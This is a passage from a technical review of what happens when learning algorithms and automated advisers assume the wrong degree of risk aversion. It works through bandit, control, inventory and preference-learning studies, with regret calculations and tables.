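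The change to the costs also has a large effect on the calculated loss. With the published value of 0.001 for both Q and Q_T, the long-run loss from assuming neutrality in the example is about 10⁻¹³ per episode, too small to see on a plot of regret. These values penalize deviations from zero so lightly that the best controller hardly reacts to them, whatever its attitude to risk. Raising Q to 0.5 makes the loss billions of times larger, though still small compared with the best score.

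### Later work

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between right and wrong values of γ in this problem. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues suggest future research on systems that run without restarting, other risk measures, lower bounds on regret, and states that the learner can only partly observe, but not on how a wrong γ affects performance.

Some later research concerns risk-neutral learners. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) shows that a greedy learner's expected regret can grow only like a power of log T, where T is now the total number of time steps, even if the data from the best policy do not identify the whole system, as can happen when some controls add nothing to the cost. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) encourages exploration by changing the cost that the learner minimises. The learner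 solves an ordinary control problem with the modified cost, and its average regret per step still tends to zero.

The algorithm in *Actor-Critic Learning for Risk-Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2025) handles risk differently, by minimising average cost subject to a limit on how unpredictable the cost of the state may be. It learns from experience without first estimating A and B. The user sets the limit through a risk-tolerance parameter, and lowering this parameter makes the controller more cautious but worsens its average performance. A user can therefore choose the wrong value here too, but the error would be in a limit on risk instead of a weight.

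*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) raises a related problem for systems with finitely many states and actions in which later rewards count for less. In these systems, the best policy for the exponential criterion may have to change over time, which makes it harder to learn. The paper's algorithms instead learn a fixed policy for an older version of the criterion, from Porteus (1975), that treats each step consistently. It was unclear how well such a policy performs by the original criterion, and the paper proves an upper bound on its score. A learner with the right parameter may therefore still optimise a slightly different objective from the one the user judges it by.

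## What have experiments in bandits, planning and preference learning found?

Few experiments outside linear control test a wrong degree of risk aversion, because most bandit studies give the algorithm the correct value throughout. Some experiments run a risk-neutral learner or planner for a risk-averse user. In those that report the user's score, the loss ranges from zero to about 18%, but very bad outcomes can become several times more likely.

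### Bandit tests with the correct value

The main algorithm of Sani and colleagues, called MV-LCB, gives each arm an index and always plays the arm with the lowest one:

index = sample variance − ρ × sample mean − (5 + ρ) × √(log(1/δ) / (2s)).

Here s is the number of times the learner has played the arm, and δ is a small probability that sets the margin for error. The last term lowers the index of arms with few plays, so the learner keeps trying them. As ρ grows, the index divided by ρ approaches minus the sum of the sample mean and a bonus for uncertainty, so the algorithm becomes the risk-neutral UCB1 in the limit.

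In their main two-arm test, Sani and colleagues set ρ to zero, so that only variance mattered. One arm had a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.05, and the other had a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The first arm has both the higher mean and the lower variance, so it is the best choice for every ρ, and a wrong value would do no harm in the long run.

A wrong value of ρ would probably even have helped in this test. According to the paper's analysis, the learner plays the worse arm at most about 2(5 + ρ)² log(1/δ) / gap² times, where the gap between the arms' scores is 0.2 + 0.5ρ. This bound is 1,250 × log(1/δ) for the correct learner, which has ρ = 0, and falls toward 8 × log(1/δ) as ρ goes to infinity and the learner becomes risk-neutral. With the paper's choice of δ and 10,000 rounds, a risk-neutral learner would play the worse arm at most about 150 times, while the bound for the correct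 learner exceeds the length of the run.

Sani and colleagues also ran tests with 15 arms and values of ρ from 0 to 10. The best arm changes with ρ in these tests, so using a wrong value could do harm. They did not measure that harm, because they compared each run with the best arm for the same ρ that the algorithm used. The results therefore show only how well the algorithm learns at each level of risk tolerance.

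The loss from assuming the wrong ρ can be calculated from the arms' means and variances. *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits* (Zhu and Tan, 2020) lists these for its tests on the same arms. Only six of the 15 arms are best for at least one value of ρ. The table shows which arm a learner settles on for each assumed ρ, and how much it loses if the true ρ is 1.

| Assumed ρ | Mean of chosen arm | Variance of chosen arm | Loss per round if the true ρ is 1 |
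|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.36 to 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.71 to 1.56 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1.56 to 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| above 4.5, including risk-neutral | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

A learner that assumes half the true ρ loses 0.04 per round, one that assumes twice the true ρ loses 0.09, and one that assumes risk neutrality loses 0.37. At ρ = 1, these losses are in the same units as the rewards. For this user, the best arm is worth as much as a sure reward of 0.31 and the arm a risk-neutral learner chooses is worth −0.06, so the user would rather receive nothing than have that learner play for them. Over the 30,000 rounds that Zhu and Tan simulated, the risk-neutral learner's loss would add up to about 11,100.

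Zhu and Tan compared their algorithms with MV-LCB for values of ρ from 0.001 to 1,000. They remark in passing that the player does not know ρ, but all their algorithms use it to choose an arm, and Zhu and Tan use the same value to measure regret.

They also tested arms that pay either 1 or 0, for which risk aversion matters much less. An arm that pays 1 with probability p has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so its score, which the learner now maximises, is

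ρp − p(1 − p) = p² − (1 − ρ)p.

As Zhu and Tan point out, the score rises with p if ρ is at least 1, so a risk-neutral learner chooses the best arm. For smaller ρ, the score is U-shaped in p, so the best arm is always the one with the highest or the lowest p. In their test, the highest and lowest p were 0.79 and 0.1, and those two arms tie at ρ = 0.11. A risk-neutral learner would lose nothing for any ρ above 0.11, and at most 0.076 per round below it.

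A smaller example from Vakili and Zhao has four arms with means 0, 1, 2 and 3 and standard deviations 1, 1, 2 and 2. The variances are therefore 1, 1, 4 and 4, and the scores to be minimised are

1, 1 − ρ, 4 − 2ρ and 4 − 3ρ.

The second arm is best for ρ between 0 and 1.5, and the fourth is best above that. A risk-neutral learner always settles on the fourth, so below 1.5 it loses (4 − 3ρ) − (1 − ρ) = 3 − 2ρ per round, which is 1 at ρ = 1 and 0.2 at ρ = 1.4. A learner can also lose by assuming too much risk aversion. If the true ρ is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it settles on the second arm and loses 1 per round. Vakili and Zhao used these arms to show that a lower ρ makes the rewards steadier but lower on average. They did not measure how a learner set to one value of ρ performs when the true value is different.

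Recent work still tends to assume that the algorithm has the right degree of risk aversion. For example, *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (2026) compares its algorithm across 200 trials with a theoretical lower limit on regret and with other risk-aware algorithms.

### Risk-neutral learners under a risk-averse score

*Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* (Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang, 2022) has the clearest bandit test of assuming the wrong degree of risk aversion. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as the features of a house it has to price. Farsang and colleagues ran the same algorithm on real data with a risk-averse and a risk-neutral setting, and scored both versions by a risk-averse measure and by average profit.

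Their measure is the expectile, which they abbreviate as EVaR. For a reward R, the expectile at level q is the number e at which

q × E[max(R − e, 0)] = (1 − q) × E[max(e − R, 0)].

At q = 0.5, shortfalls and surpluses count equally, so e is the mean. The risk-averse version used q = 0.2, so each unit of shortfall counted four times as much as a unit of surplus. Under this version, a coin flip that pays 1 or 0 scores 0.2 instead of 0.5.

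In two of the pricing tasks, the learner chose a listing price for a house. It earned its chosen price if that was no higher than the actual listing price in the data, and nothing otherwise. In the third, it quoted one of eight premium levels to a life insurance customer. A quote above the right level lost the customer, and each level below it reduced profit by a tenth of the maximum. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals.

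| Data | Learner | Expectile at q = 0.2 | Average profit | No sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King County houses | risk-averse | 18.2–18.7 | 26.3–26.7 | 8.8–9.1% |
| King County houses | risk-neutral | 17.2–17.6 | 28.0–28.4 | 17.5–18.1% |
| Perth houses | risk-averse | 22.2–22.5 | 29.6–29.9 | 9.5–9.9% |
| Perth houses | risk-neutral | 18.0–18.5 | 31.0–31.4 | 23.3–23.8% |
| Life insurance | risk-averse | 41.4–41.7 | 53.4–53.8 | 0.05–0.09% |
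| Life insurance | risk-neutral | 38.7–39.4 | 60.6–61.2 | 16.4–17.0% |

Each learner did better on its own score in all three tasks, and none of the paired intervals overlap. Which error was worse depended on the task. At the interval midpoints, the risk-neutral learner lost about 18% of a risk-averse seller's score on the Perth data, while the risk-averse learner lost about 5% of a risk-neutral seller's profit. For life insurance, the losses were 6% and 12%, in the same order. On the King County data, both were about 6%.

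These results include the rounds when the learners were still exploring, so they combine learning regret with misspecification loss. The risk-averse learner has the harder task, with a regret bound at least 2.5 times that of the risk-neutral learner, but it still did better on the risk-averse score. The algorithm targets the expectile for each customer or house separately, whereas the table reports the expectile of the whole stream of profits, so even the risk-averse learner was not optimising exactly the score in the table.

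In another test, the learner decided how many bicycles to stock in Chicago, Washington and London. Each bicycle cost a third of the revenue it could earn. The risk-averse learner ordered cautiously and sold its entire stock more often, but its average profit was lower by about 42% in Chicago, 21% in Washington and 26% in London. Farsang and colleagues did not report a risk-averse score for this test, so it measures only how much profit a risk-neutral manager would lose through too much caution.

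In a test on Microsoft's data-processing system Scope, a learner chose settings for database queries, with the risk that a query would run more slowly than with the default settings. Making the learner more cautious by lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 cut these slowdowns by more than half and kept nearly all of the average improvement. But extreme caution was counterproductive, since other values of q did better on both measures than values below 0.0001. At such low values, the learner's objective depends on very rare outcomes, which also weakens the regret bound.

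How often the user will act on the choice also affects whether risk neutrality does harm. *Risk-Averse Explore-Then-Commit Algorithms for Finite-Time Bandits* (Yekkehkhany, Arian and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner that can try each arm many times without penalty, for instance by simulating medical treatments, and must then choose one for a single use. It defines the best arm as the one most likely to give the highest reward. In its main example, one arm gives a reward of about 3. The other gives about 1 with probability 0.6 and about 8 with probability 0.4, so its mean is higher, at 3.8, but it gives less than the first arm 60% of the time.

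UCB, the risk-neutral algorithm in the comparison, did badly in this example because it is designed to find the arm with the higher mean. It did as well as the other algorithms in an example where the arm with the higher mean was also more likely to give the larger reward. The risk-neutral choice also becomes correct in the main example if the user plays the chosen arm twice, because the steady arm then yields about 6 in total, while the other yields about 9 or more with probability 0.64.

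Yekkehkhany and colleagues also varied the settings of two risk-averse algorithms, one based on mean and variance and one on CVaR, with 100 trials of each arm. A value of ρ that worked well in one example worked badly in another. This is easy to reproduce. In the main example, the mean-variance criterion picks the steady arm for any ρ below about 14.5. But if one arm has mean 10 and variance 10 and another has mean 1 and variance 1, it picks the second whenever ρ is below 1, even if the first always gives a higher reward. Part of the problem is the criterion, which can penalise an arm for variation in rewards that are all better than the alternative. In their main comparison, Yekkehkhany and colleagues tried three values for each algorithm and showed only the best result, which hides most of the loss from choosing a wrong value.

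*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* compares a learner that is averse to its own uncertainty about the arms with ordinary Thompson sampling, scoring both by this risk-averse standard. The risk-averse version had lower regret at all three levels of risk aversion tested, though its advantage was smaller at milder levels. Unlike the loss from a wrong γ, the loss from using Thompson sampling here should fade as data accumulate. In the grid test, the most risk-averse version took 253 seconds of computing time and Thompson sampling took 10.

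Risk-neutral and risk-averse policies sometimes perform almost the same. In an eight-stage bandit problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026), the risk-neutral policy earned 13.01 on average with a standard deviation of 2.41, and the risk-averse policy earned 12.96 with a standard deviation of 2.34. The variances differ by about 0.32, so under the approximate rule of mean minus γ/2 times the variance, only users with γ above about 0.32 would prefer the risk-averse policy. According to the paper, once the learner has found the best arm, it can reduce the remaining risk only by spreading its choices over other arms, which lowers the mean. In some of its other experiments, the risk-averse policy also had the higher mean, presumably because caution made it less sensitive to errors in the model.

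### An inventory problem with a known model

Marthe and colleagues compared risk-neutral and risk-averse policies in a problem where the planner knows all the probabilities. There is no learning regret, so the whole difference between the policies is misspecification loss.

A shop can hold up to 10 units of a product and decides how many to order in each of 10 periods. Demand in each period is the number of heads in 10 coin flips. The shop earns 4 per unit sold and pays 1 for each unit in stock at the start of a period and 2 for each unit ordered. Marthe and colleagues also include a fixed charge of 3 in the ordering cost. Under the best policies, the shop orders only when stock is at or below a certain level, and then orders enough to bring it up to a second level. Both levels can change from period to period.

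They found 20 policies, each optimal for some value of the exponential criterion's parameter, and picked the best of the 20 for each risk measure. One of these measures is value at risk (VaR), the level that profit stays at or below with a given probability. The table compares these policies with the risk-neutral policy and with a "nested" policy, which applies the user's risk measure at every step instead of once to the total profit.

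| Measure | Best of the 20 | Risk-neutral | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5% | 32.54 | 31.45 | 30.00 |
| CVaR at 10% | 35.56 | 34.68 | 33.80 |
| VaR at 5% | 37 | 36 | 35 |
| VaR at 10% | 40 | 40 | 38 |

For a user who cares about CVaR at 5%, risk neutrality costs 1.09, or about 3%. At 10%, it costs 0.88. The two policies tie on VaR at 10%, but VaR is too coarse here to show a small difference. It can change only in whole steps because all prices and costs, and therefore total profit, are whole numbers.

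In this problem, the nested policy did worse than the risk-neutral one on all four measures, because applying the risk measure at every step changes the objective. It lost 2.54 on CVaR at 5%, more than twice as much as the risk-neutral policy, even though it used the user's own measure and level.

Marthe and colleagues also used a mathematical bound to choose the parameter of the exponential criterion, instead of checking each of the 20 policies against the user's measure. The resulting policy scored 32.28 on CVaR at 5%, 0.26 worse than the best of the 20. This rough choice of parameter avoided about three quarters of the loss from assuming risk neutrality.

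The differences are much larger for the probability of a very bad result. The next table shows the probability that total profit is at most a given fraction of the highest achievable average.

| Fraction of the best average | Best of the 20 | Risk-neutral | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.0000126 | 0.000111 | 0.00000063 |
| One third | 0.000084 | 0.000424 | 0.0000082 |
| One half | 0.00326 | 0.00573 | 0.00079 |

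The risk-neutral policy is about nine times as likely as the best of the 20 to earn no more than a quarter of the best average, but only 1.8 times as likely to earn no more than half of it. The first outcome is very rare, with a probability of about 1 in 9,000 for the risk-neutral policy and 1 in 79,000 for the cautious one. A shop that minds this outcome little more than an ordinary bad season would hardly notice the difference.

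Comparing the risk-neutral policy with the best of the 20 policies understates the loss from risk neutrality, because the best possible policy for these probabilities also takes account of the profit so far, which none of the 20 does. That policy has about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of earning no more than a quarter of the average, and the risk-neutral policy is about 176 times as likely to do this badly. The CVaR losses are lower bounds for the same reason.

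### Learning from a user's choices

In the bandit and inventory experiments, the rewards or profits are given. A system that uses people's choices to learn what they want faces a further problem, because a choice between uncertain outcomes depends on both what a person values and their attitude to risk.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed cumulative prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. It differs from average reward mainly in giving rare extreme outcomes more weight than their probability warrants and in counting losses more than gains of the same size. Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, illustrate the weighting of probabilities with a choice between saving 200 lives for certain and a 35% chance of saving 600. The gamble saves 210 on average, so a risk-neutral learner picks it. Under a common weighting formula with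 its parameter set at 0.5, the 35% chance counts as about 30%. The gamble is then worth only 182 lives, 18 fewer than the certain option.

This result is sensitive to the parameter. The two options tie when it is about 0.57, and at 0.61, the value Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments, the gamble is worth about 207. A learner that assumed 0.61 for a user whose true value was 0.5 would make the same mistake as a risk-neutral one. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's curve for the value of gains, which Dey and colleagues leave out of the example, would make the certain option better even at 0.61.

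Their algorithm estimates average rewards from the data and uses the probability weights only to choose an action, so it could still estimate the rewards correctly with the wrong weighting formula. Similarly, a wrong γ doesn't affect the estimates of the system in Xu and colleagues' control algorithms. But when an algorithm learns from a user's choices, assuming the wrong attitude to risk also distorts what it learns about the user's values.

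In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, they simulated 50 outcomes and recorded five features, listed here with the weights the simulated users gave them: the smallest distance to a pedestrian (0.10), how far pedestrians had to move aside (−0.20), progress towards the goal (0.30), smoothness of the path (0.05) and the number of collisions (−0.25).

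The users compared pairs of actions. The probability of preferring action A to action B was

1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B)))),

where V is the value of an action to the user and β sets how consistent the choices are. One kind of user valued an action by its average outcome. The other followed prospect theory, in either of two versions: one with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, where losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and a stronger one, where they count three times as much and probabilities are more distorted.

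Two learners then tried to infer the users' values from their choices. One assumed that users cared about average outcomes, while the other assumed prospect theory and estimated its parameters together with the feature weights. Tung and colleagues tested both learners on scenes not used for training and measured regret as the difference in value between the action the user would choose and the action the learner chose. They ran each comparison with five random seeds.

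Each learner had lower regret than the other with the kind of user it was built for. With both prospect-theory users, the matching learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more choices, while the average-outcome learner's regret stayed higher. Tung and colleagues plot the regret but do not report numerical values, and they describe the results as preliminary.

More data does not fully correct the average-outcome learner, because no single value for collisions fits the user's choices both when collisions are unlikely and when they are likely. In the stronger version of prospect theory, an event with probability p gets the weight exp(−√(−log p)) if it is the worst outcome and counts as a loss. A collision in one of the 50 simulated outcomes has a probability of 2% but a weight of about 14%, seven times as much. To fit the user's choices, the learner has to assign collisions a far worse value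 than the user does. But a collision with a probability of 50% has a weight of only about 44%, so the exaggerated value leads to wrong predictions when collisions are likely.

Assuming prospect theory for a user who chooses by average outcome does less lasting harm than the opposite mistake. Average-outcome choice is a limiting case of prospect theory, in which losses count the same as gains and probabilities are undistorted, so the prospect-theory learner can still come close to the right answer. Tung and colleagues attribute its higher regret to its additional parameters, which may take more data to estimate.

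## Can the learner find out the right degree of risk aversion?

A learner can estimate its user's degree of risk aversion, γ, but it has to observe the user's choices, ask questions, or watch how the user corrects its decisions. Costs and rewards alone are not enough, because they show how the system behaves but not which outcomes the user prefers.

How much the learner can infer about γ from an observation depends on the options. If an investor can put any share m of their wealth into a risky asset and chooses well, the learner can solve Merton's formula to get the exact value, γ = (μ − r)/(mσ²). In the earlier example, a share of 37.5% means that γ is 4. A choice between two fixed options gives only a bound on γ. A user who picks A over B in the two-option example must have a γ above 1/12, but it could be 0.1 or 10. Corrections work in the same way. If the investor changes the adviser's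 75% to 37.5%, the adviser learns the value of γ, but if the investor only complains that 75% is too risky, the adviser learns just that γ is above 2.

### What learning γ is worth

In problems where the action can vary smoothly, a small error in γ̂ costs about c(γ̂ − γ)² per round, where c is a constant that depends on the problem. Suppose that each round brings a free answer equal to γ plus a random error, and that these errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average of k answers has an expected squared error of s²/k, so the expected loss over N rounds is about

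c s² (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ c s² log N.

Answers usually take up the user's time. If each question costs κ, and the learner asks n questions at the start and then stops, it pays κn for the questions and loses about c s²/n in every later round. The total is about

κn + c s²N/n.

The derivative with respect to n is κ − c s²N/n². It is zero at

n = s√(cN/κ), where the total is 2s√(cκN).

At this point, asking questions adds as much regret as the remaining error does. Total regret now grows like √N instead of N. In a run four times as long, the learner should ask twice as many questions, and its total regret doubles.

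Asking isn't always worthwhile. A learner that never asks and keeps an error of e loses c e²N, which is less than the 2s√(cκN) lost by asking as long as N is below 4κs²/(c e⁴). Halving the initial error makes this threshold 16 times as large, so a designer with a good first guess may never need to ask.

If the answers were perfectly consistent, the learner would need far fewer questions. In the example with two options, changing A's mean cost to M moves the breakpoint to (M − 9)/12. If γ lies between 0 and 0.2, the learner can set M to 10.2, which puts the breakpoint at 0.1, and the answer rules out half the range. Each further question can halve what remains, so ten questions narrow the range to about 0.0002. The squared error falls by a factor of four with every question, and the learner needs only about log N questions.

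Real answers are noisy, but a systematic error does more harm than noise. If the answers average γ + b instead of γ, the estimate converges to γ + b, and the learner keeps losing c b² per round no matter how many questions it asks.

### An adviser that can ask or act

Alsabah and colleagues study an automated investment adviser that faces this trade-off. The adviser knows how the market behaves but not how risk-averse the client is, which is the reverse of the usual bandit problem. Each month it either chooses a portfolio itself or asks the client to choose one, at a cost of κ to the client. The client's γ may differ between markets with low, medium and high volatility, so the adviser has three values to learn.

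Clients make mistakes in this model. When asked to choose a portfolio, a client acts on a randomly drawn level of risk aversion that equals the true γ only on average. The adviser infers this level from each chosen portfolio and averages the results separately for each market state. After a fixed number of questions in a state, it makes all later decisions in that state without consulting the client.

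With high probability, the adviser's expected result over the next τ months is within ε of what it could achieve if it knew γ, except in a limited number of months. That number is at most of order

τ² r C log(1/δ) / ε,

where r is the largest possible monthly reward, C is the total number of questions over all states, and 2δ is the permitted probability of failure. It does not grow with the length of the run. The theorem does not say how much the client loses along the way, and Alsabah and colleagues leave the analysis of regret to future research.

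They also derive how many questions are enough to find the right γ on a grid with spacing ξ. If the client's mistakes have variance σ², at most 1 + 4σ²/(δξ²) questions are needed in each state to find it with probability 1 − δ. In their simulations, γ lay between 2.2 and 8.3 in steps of 0.1, and mistakes of up to 3 in either direction were equally likely, which gives a variance of 3.1. For 95% certainty, the bound is about 24,800 questions per state, or over 2,000 years of monthly questions. Yet with only five questions per state, the simulated adviser nearly matched, within two years, the results of one that knew γ from the start.

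The bound is so high partly because it holds for any distribution of mistakes, and partly because it requires finding the exact grid value, which the client hardly needs. The formula for the best number of questions is a more useful guide. Alsabah and colleagues score a portfolio by its mean return minus γ times its variance. For a client with γ = 5.2 in the medium-volatility market, c is about 0.00005 per month. They put the cost of a question at 0.08% of wealth, based on an hour's work at $29.51 and an account of $37,500. In a month when the client chooses, the client's mistakes cost about another 0.03%. Over ten years, about five of them in this market state, the best number of questions is about three.

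In the simulations, the adviser did better than clients who chose their own portfolio every month, both those who made no mistakes but spent an hour a month deciding and those who made mistakes but whose time was treated as costless. Its advantage over the second group depends on averaging, which works because the simulated mistakes cancel out.

Mistakes may not cancel out in practice. Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same investors answered six standard questionnaires, and the correlations between the results were low. If a client with γ = 5.2 consistently chose as if it were 4.2, the adviser would settle on 4.2 however often they asked, and the client would lose about 0.09% a year in the medium-volatility market.

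### When risk aversion changes

Averaging old answers makes sense only if γ stays the same. In the model of Capponi and colleagues, γ changes with age, with the state of the economy, and with personal events such as a change in income. The adviser can allow for age and the economy between meetings, but it learns about personal events only when it next meets the client.

Recent market returns distort the client's report, which is the true value multiplied by

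exp(−β × average unexpected monthly return since the last meeting).

With β = 4 and monthly meetings, a return five percentage points below expectations raises the reported γ by 22%. With yearly meetings, one such month and eleven ordinary ones raise it by less than 2%. More frequent meetings therefore give the adviser more recent but more distorted information.

Capponi and colleagues measure the average relative error in the client's risk tolerance, 1/γ. With φ months between meetings, it is approximately

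√(2/π) × [(1 − q) βσ/√φ + q √(β²σ²/φ + σ_ε²)], with q = p(φ − 1)/2.

Here σ is the market's monthly volatility, p is the monthly probability of a personal event, and σ_ε is the typical size of its effect on the logarithm of γ. The factor q is roughly the chance that an event has happened since the last meeting. They prove that one value of φ minimises this expression. With settings from their examples (β = 4, a yearly volatility of 20%, p = 5% and σ_ε = 0.64), the error is 18% with monthly meetings, 12% with meetings every four months, and 18% with yearly meetings.

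However, the client's loss grows with the square of the error, so a large personal change that the adviser misses for months does more harm than several small distortions. Minimising the squared error instead of the average error shortens the best gap to about two months.

Meetings also take time, which this model ignores. If each one costs κ, the average monthly loss is about

(κ + cβ²σ²)/φ + c v (φ − 1)/2,

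where v is the variance that personal events add to the relative error each month, and c is now the monthly loss per unit of squared relative error. For the Merton investor with γ = 4 and the cost of 0.08% from Alsabah and colleagues, the best gap is eight or nine months. Even then, the client loses about 0.2% a year for as long as the arrangement lasts. When γ keeps changing, regret grows in proportion to time again, and the adviser can only reduce the rate.

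Some firms discourage clients from changing their risk score often. Capponi and colleagues quote the guidelines of Wealthfront, an automated adviser that allows one change a month and suggests that clients who attempt more than three in a year try another manager.

### When the learner is told about the change

*Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) considers an easier case, in which the CVaR level α changes over time but the algorithm is given the current level. The algorithm doesn't have to infer anything about the user and only needs to adapt its decisions quickly enough. Regret is measured against the best decision for each round's costs and risk level.

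Let V_α be the total variation in the level, which is the sum of |α_t − α_{t−1}| over all rounds, and let V_f be a similar measure of how much the costs change. If the learner observes how costs respond to small changes in its decision, and has enough samples, its regret over T rounds is at most about

T^(2/3) (V_α + V_f)^(1/3).

If the learner observes only the costs, its regret bound is about T^(4/5) (V_α + V_f)^(1/5). If the risk level only rises or only falls, V_α stays below 1 however long the run. If the costs are also fairly stable, the average regret per round tends to zero. If the risk level swings by a fixed amount in every round, V_α is proportional to T, and so is the bound.

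Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on a car park that sets its price to keep occupancy close to a target. An algorithm that ignored changes in the risk level had higher regret than one that followed them. They show this as curves, but the loss can be calculated from the model. In one test, the target is 70% and the level switches between 0.1 and 0.8. The best price is 1.98 when the level is 0.1 and 1.84 when it is 0.8. Charging 1.84 at level 0.1 raises the score, where lower is better, by 14%, and charging 1.98 at level 0.8 raises it by 5%.

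In another test, the level moves once, from 0.5 to 0.8. Keeping the old level would raise the score by less than 1% at the new target of 70%. Wang and colleagues describe this move as becoming more conservative, but by their own formula for CVaR, a level of 0.8 is closer to risk-neutral. They also note that the level has no effect on the best decision if the cost is the sum of a random part and a part that depends on the decision.

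### Inferring a risk measure from noisy choices

The advisers described so far already have the formula that describes the client and need to find only the number in it. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023), the learner has to find the risk measure itself, along with the user's costs. It has a finite list of candidates that includes the right one, and it designs the situations in which the user has to choose. Under technical conditions, for any two candidates there is a situation that distinguishes them, so the learner eventually finds the right one even if it designs its questions at random. In simulations, it did so much faster with carefully designed questions. The proofs assume that the user always makes the best choice.

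In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) drop this assumption. Their simulated user compares two portfolios and picks the preferred one with probability p above one half. The candidate risk measures weight outcomes by their rank from best to worst, and include CVaR, value at risk, and the gap between a high and a low quantile.

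The method starts with equal weights on all candidate measures. After each answer, it multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.55 if that measure favours the chosen portfolio and by 0.45 if it doesn't, then rescales the weights to add up to one. It asks the question that best separates the two leading candidates, except that 1% of the time it picks the two candidates at random.

Each question that separates the true measure from a rival raises the logarithm of the odds in favor of the true measure by 0.2 × (2p − 1) on average. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 29 such questions if p is 0.9 and about 115 if p is 0.6. This agrees with the simulations, in which the method had tentatively identified the right measure after about 100 rounds even at p = 0.6. A hundred questions is a lot to ask of a real person, and Liu and colleagues name fatigue as one reason answers become less reliable.

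They also prove that the total weight on wrong candidates shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. The guaranteed rate is extremely slow because the proof relies only on the pairs picked at random. With the 19 candidates in their experiments and p = 0.9, the guarantee becomes useful only after the user has answered more than 200 billion questions. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from the simulations.

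Liu and colleagues also tried true measures that were missing from the list. In each case the method settled on a similar one.

| User's true measure | Measure the method settled on |
|---|---|
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | Average loss in the worst 10% |
| Average loss between the 60% and 90% quantiles | Average loss between the 70% and 90% quantiles |
| Gap between the 40% and 60% quantiles | Gap between the 30% and 70% quantiles |

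The weight on the wrong measure rose to one, as the weight on the true measure would have, so a high weight does not show that the list included the true measure.

An error in the degree of risk aversion may do little harm. For normally distributed costs, CVaR is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations for the worst 5% of outcomes, and the mean plus 1.75 for the worst 10%. The two measures rank a pair of options differently only if the riskier one saves between 1.75 and 2.06 units of mean cost for each extra unit of standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tested how well preferences were inferred separately from how policies were chosen, so they did not measure how much a user would lose from such an error.

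### What choices leave open

If every choice falls on the same side of a breakpoint, the learner cannot narrow γ down any further. This does no harm while the options stay the same. But if an option with a sure cost of 10.3 is added to A and B, a user with γ = 0.1 should stay with A, which scores 10.05 for that user. A user with γ = 1 should switch to the new option, because A scores 10.5 at that level of risk aversion.

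*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the same behaviour in one environment can be optimal under two different attitudes to risk, and that another policy can be almost optimal under one of them and far from optimal under the other. Observing the user in several environments can reveal which attitude the user has. An adviser that asks its own questions can choose options whose breakpoints, the levels of risk aversion at which the user's preference switches, lie within the range that is still uncertain.

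Noise in a user's choices creates another ambiguity. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that economists often model inconsistent choices by adding unobserved random shocks to the value of each option. Tung and colleagues simulated users with a choice formula in which β measures consistency. Under that formula, a user who picks A over B 70% of the time could have γ = 0.1 and a β of about 4.2, or γ = 0.2 and a β of about 0.6. Repeating the same question would measure the 70% more precisely but would not distinguish between these two explanations, whereas questions with a different breakpoint would.

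A learner cannot find the right measure, however many questions it asks, if that measure lies outside the family it considers. As explained earlier, no single CVaR level matches the exponential criterion at both small and large stakes. The same is true of every measure in the family used by Liu and colleagues, because doubling all costs never changes which option ranks best under such a measure. In the preference-learning simulations of Tung and colleagues, more data also did not make up for a wrong model of the user.

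Choices also don't show whether a change in behaviour reflects a new preference or a mistake. Many investors sell shares in recessions, when the expected reward for risk tends to be higher. Capponi and colleagues simulated ten years of investing with 60% of wealth in shares during good times. Cutting that proportion by 30% in recessions gave an average return of 5.3% a year, compared with 6.1% for keeping it constant. The standard deviation of the yearly return across simulations was 2.9 percentage points with the cuts and 3.2 without.

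They suggest that the adviser encourage clients to keep the share constant. That is good advice if the extra caution is a passing reaction to bad news. But if the client has really become more risk-averse, the adviser would be using too low a value of γ, and the higher average return would not show that the client was better off.

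## What can such simulations show, and what can they not?

A simulation can show that the degree of risk aversion an algorithm assumes sometimes matters. One system in which a wrong value raises regret is enough to show this, and Xu and colleagues reported higher average regret with wrong values in all three systems they tested. Their curves also show the size of the gap in each system after a given number of episodes.

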